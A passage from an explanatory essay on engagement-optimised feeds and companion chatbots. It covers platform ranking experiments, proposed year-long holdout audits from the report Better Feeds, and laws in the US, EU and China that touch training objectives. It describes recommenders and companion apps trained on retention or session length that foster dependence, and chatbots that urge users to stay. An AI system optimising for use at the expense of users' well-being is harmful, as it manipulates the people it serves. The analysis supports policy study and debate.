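- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
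- Facebook removed most of its quality terms for a random group of users. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen. After two years it was lower.

Short tests would have given the wrong answer in both cases, even for a company that cared only about use. Abandoning engagement ranking has reduced use much more. When Facebook and Instagram gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranked feeds. These comparisons aren't quite fair to other alternatives to engagement ranking, because a chronological feed also removes the quality terms and can fill with spam.

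These results show that some engagement isn't worth having even by the company's own measure of success, which was still how much people used the product. They therefore don't show that users became less dependent. Direct evidence on welfare is limited. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a large change meant to favour "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Ranking changes have generally moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

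Some users could be seriously harmured even if the average effect is small. If a change lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for one user in twenty and left the rest alone, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. A company would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Large platforms have enough users for this, but a small companion app may not.

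### Keeping some users on last year's product

In a holdout test, a company keeps a random group of users on an old version while everyone else receives its updates. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts the Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together, recommends that platforms run such tests continuously for at least twelve months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor examine them. A platform would freeze its design for the holdout group each year, with exceptions only for changes that reduce direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue.

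The comparison would cover retention, people's accounts of their experience, and measures of harms and benefits such as well-being. Because it tests a whole year of updates together, a company wouldn't have to reveal what any single update did. It would also detect effects that are too small to cause concern in any one launch but add up over many.

Moehring and colleagues want an auditor because a company could easily make its new product look good. If it stopped retraining the old version's models, the holdout group's recommendations would get stale and the updates would seem to have improved people's lives. The holdout users would also have to be representative of other users.

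The choice of measures matters even more. If users stayed, a year-long retention test would favour policy B from the ten-day example by even more than a week-long test would. Only the welfare questions would count against policy B. A holdout also can't reveal harm a product was already doing when the company froze it, because both groups continue to experience that harm.

*Better Feeds* also asks platforms to offer at least one recommender that serves "long-term user value", meaning what people want for themselves when they think ahead, and to make it the default for minors. Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept them hidden when hiding was the default. A platform that doesn't know what serves minors in the long run would have to give them a non-personalised feed, so it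 would have a commercial reason to find out.

Two of the report's other proposals concern the reward more directly. Platforms would publish which signals carry the most weight in ranking, using four bands instead of exact numbers, and the measures they use to judge their product teams. For countries with fewer constitutional limits than the United States, Moehring and colleagues add that platforms should measure harm to groups at risk, and suggest combining records of very frequent or night-time use with surveys about regret, sleep and unwanted use. A training penalty would need a similar label, though they propose this measure for public reporting, not training.

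### Which laws reach the training objective?

None of the main laws tells a company what its reward should be, but some come closer than others.

| Law | Main point of action | Does it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's and California's addictive-feed laws | The personal data behind a minor's feed | Only indirectly |
| California's companion chatbot law | Replies and interface | No |
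| Minnesota's social media manipulation law | Disclosure of ranking signals and experiments | It exposes the objective without changing it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Disclosure, a choice of feed, and reduction of risks | Possibly, through enforcement |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services | Design goals, replies and interface | Most directly, in the draft |

New York and California have passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform can provide a minor with an "addictive feed", which they define by its use of personal data rather than by its aim. Without that consent, a platform could show every teenager the same videos, ranked by how long the average viewer watches, but could not use a teenager's data to choose videos that she would be glad to have seen. The laws may still reduce use, because personalisation makes a feed more gripping.

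New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for applying it. California's has been in court since 2024, when NetChoice, a trade association, argued that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal judge let the restrictions on feeds stand but blocked some other provisions, and an appeals court largely agreed in September 2025. The judge distinguished between parts of an algorithm that express a view, such as decisions about what content to allow, and parts that serve a function, such as maximising time spent. If higher courts accept that distinction, American legislators may have more freedom to regulate an algorithm's objective than they have used so far.

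California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The legislature removed that clause, which might have covered training that rewards session length. As enacted, the law lets an operator train on session length as long as the chatbot gives the required reminders.

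In 2024, Minnesota instead passed a law requiring platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement. They must also disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. This includes launch tests, which most other laws don't cover. But companies can only report effects they measure, so the requirement may also discourage them from looking for harm. American courts have blocked several other disclosure and child-safety laws on free-speech grounds.

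The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. When *Better Feeds* appeared in March 2025, only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about how they weighted their signals, and both gave engagement the most weight. No platform had disclosed the metrics it used to judge its systems or teams. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but few people choose it.

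The Digital Services Act's broader duty to reduce systemic risks may matter more than the choice of feed it gives users. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. It criticised TikTok for ignoring possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Rewarding a recommender for short return times encourages people to open the app more often. The Commission also suggested that TikTok might have to change its recommender as well as features such as infinite scroll. The preliminary finding doesn't bind TikTok, but a final decision along these lines would bring European law closer to regulating the training objective than the choice of feed has.

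China's rules on human-like interaction services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 barred providers from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to assess users' dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. The last requirement would discourage the messages some companion apps send urging users to stay when they say goodbye.

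A ban on a design goal fits deliberate manipulation better than training on logs, which can produce dependence without anyone wanting it. A company could truthfully say that its goal was retention. To cover that case, a regulator would have to look at results, for example by asking whether compulsive use had risen since the last update. The draft's duty to assess dependence could supply such evidence if the company's detector were reliable.

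American courts may make companies pay for the harm their products cause before legislators do. In 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found against Meta and Google in a case about the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. Hundreds of other families and school districts have sued social media companies, and 42 states have taken action against Meta. Plaintiffs tend to attack a product's design because a federal law, Section 230, often protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Damages give a company a reason to find out whether its product harms people, and perhaps also a reason not to record the findings, but they don't specify what the company should optimise.

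### The cost of going first

Companies usually object that if they restrain themselves, they will lose users to competitors that don't. Moehring and colleagues think misaligned incentives are the main reason alternatives to engagement ranking remain rare. Investors want growth every quarter, companies reward teams for short-term gains, and a change whose benefits take a year to appear may look like a failure in its first month. Long tests, surveys and audits also cost money.

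An invented example shows how much of the loss comes from acting alone. Two companion apps each get 100 hours of use a day. If only the first stops rewarding use, it loses 10 of those hours, 6 to its rival and 4 to sleep. The table shows the first app's hours.

| | Rival keeps rewarding use | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| First app keeps rewarding use | 100 | 106 |
| First app stops | 90 | 96 |

The first app loses 10 hours if it stops, whatever its rival does. If a law made both stop, each would lose only 4. Each would then have 96 hours instead of 100, because users would spend the other 4 asleep, as the law intends. The two companies would therefore have no commercial reason to agree to stop together or to welcome the law.

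Companies sometimes act alone. YouTube and Facebook both accepted less engagement for a time, OpenAI retrained its model before any American law required it to, and Character.ai turned away its teenage users. Their reasons included lawsuits, bad publicity and the risk of losing users. Clickbait eventually drives people away, so a company that waits long enough can drop it in its own interest. Dependence doesn't correct itself in this way, because people like Ben keep coming back and the company's retention figures look better the longer it waits.
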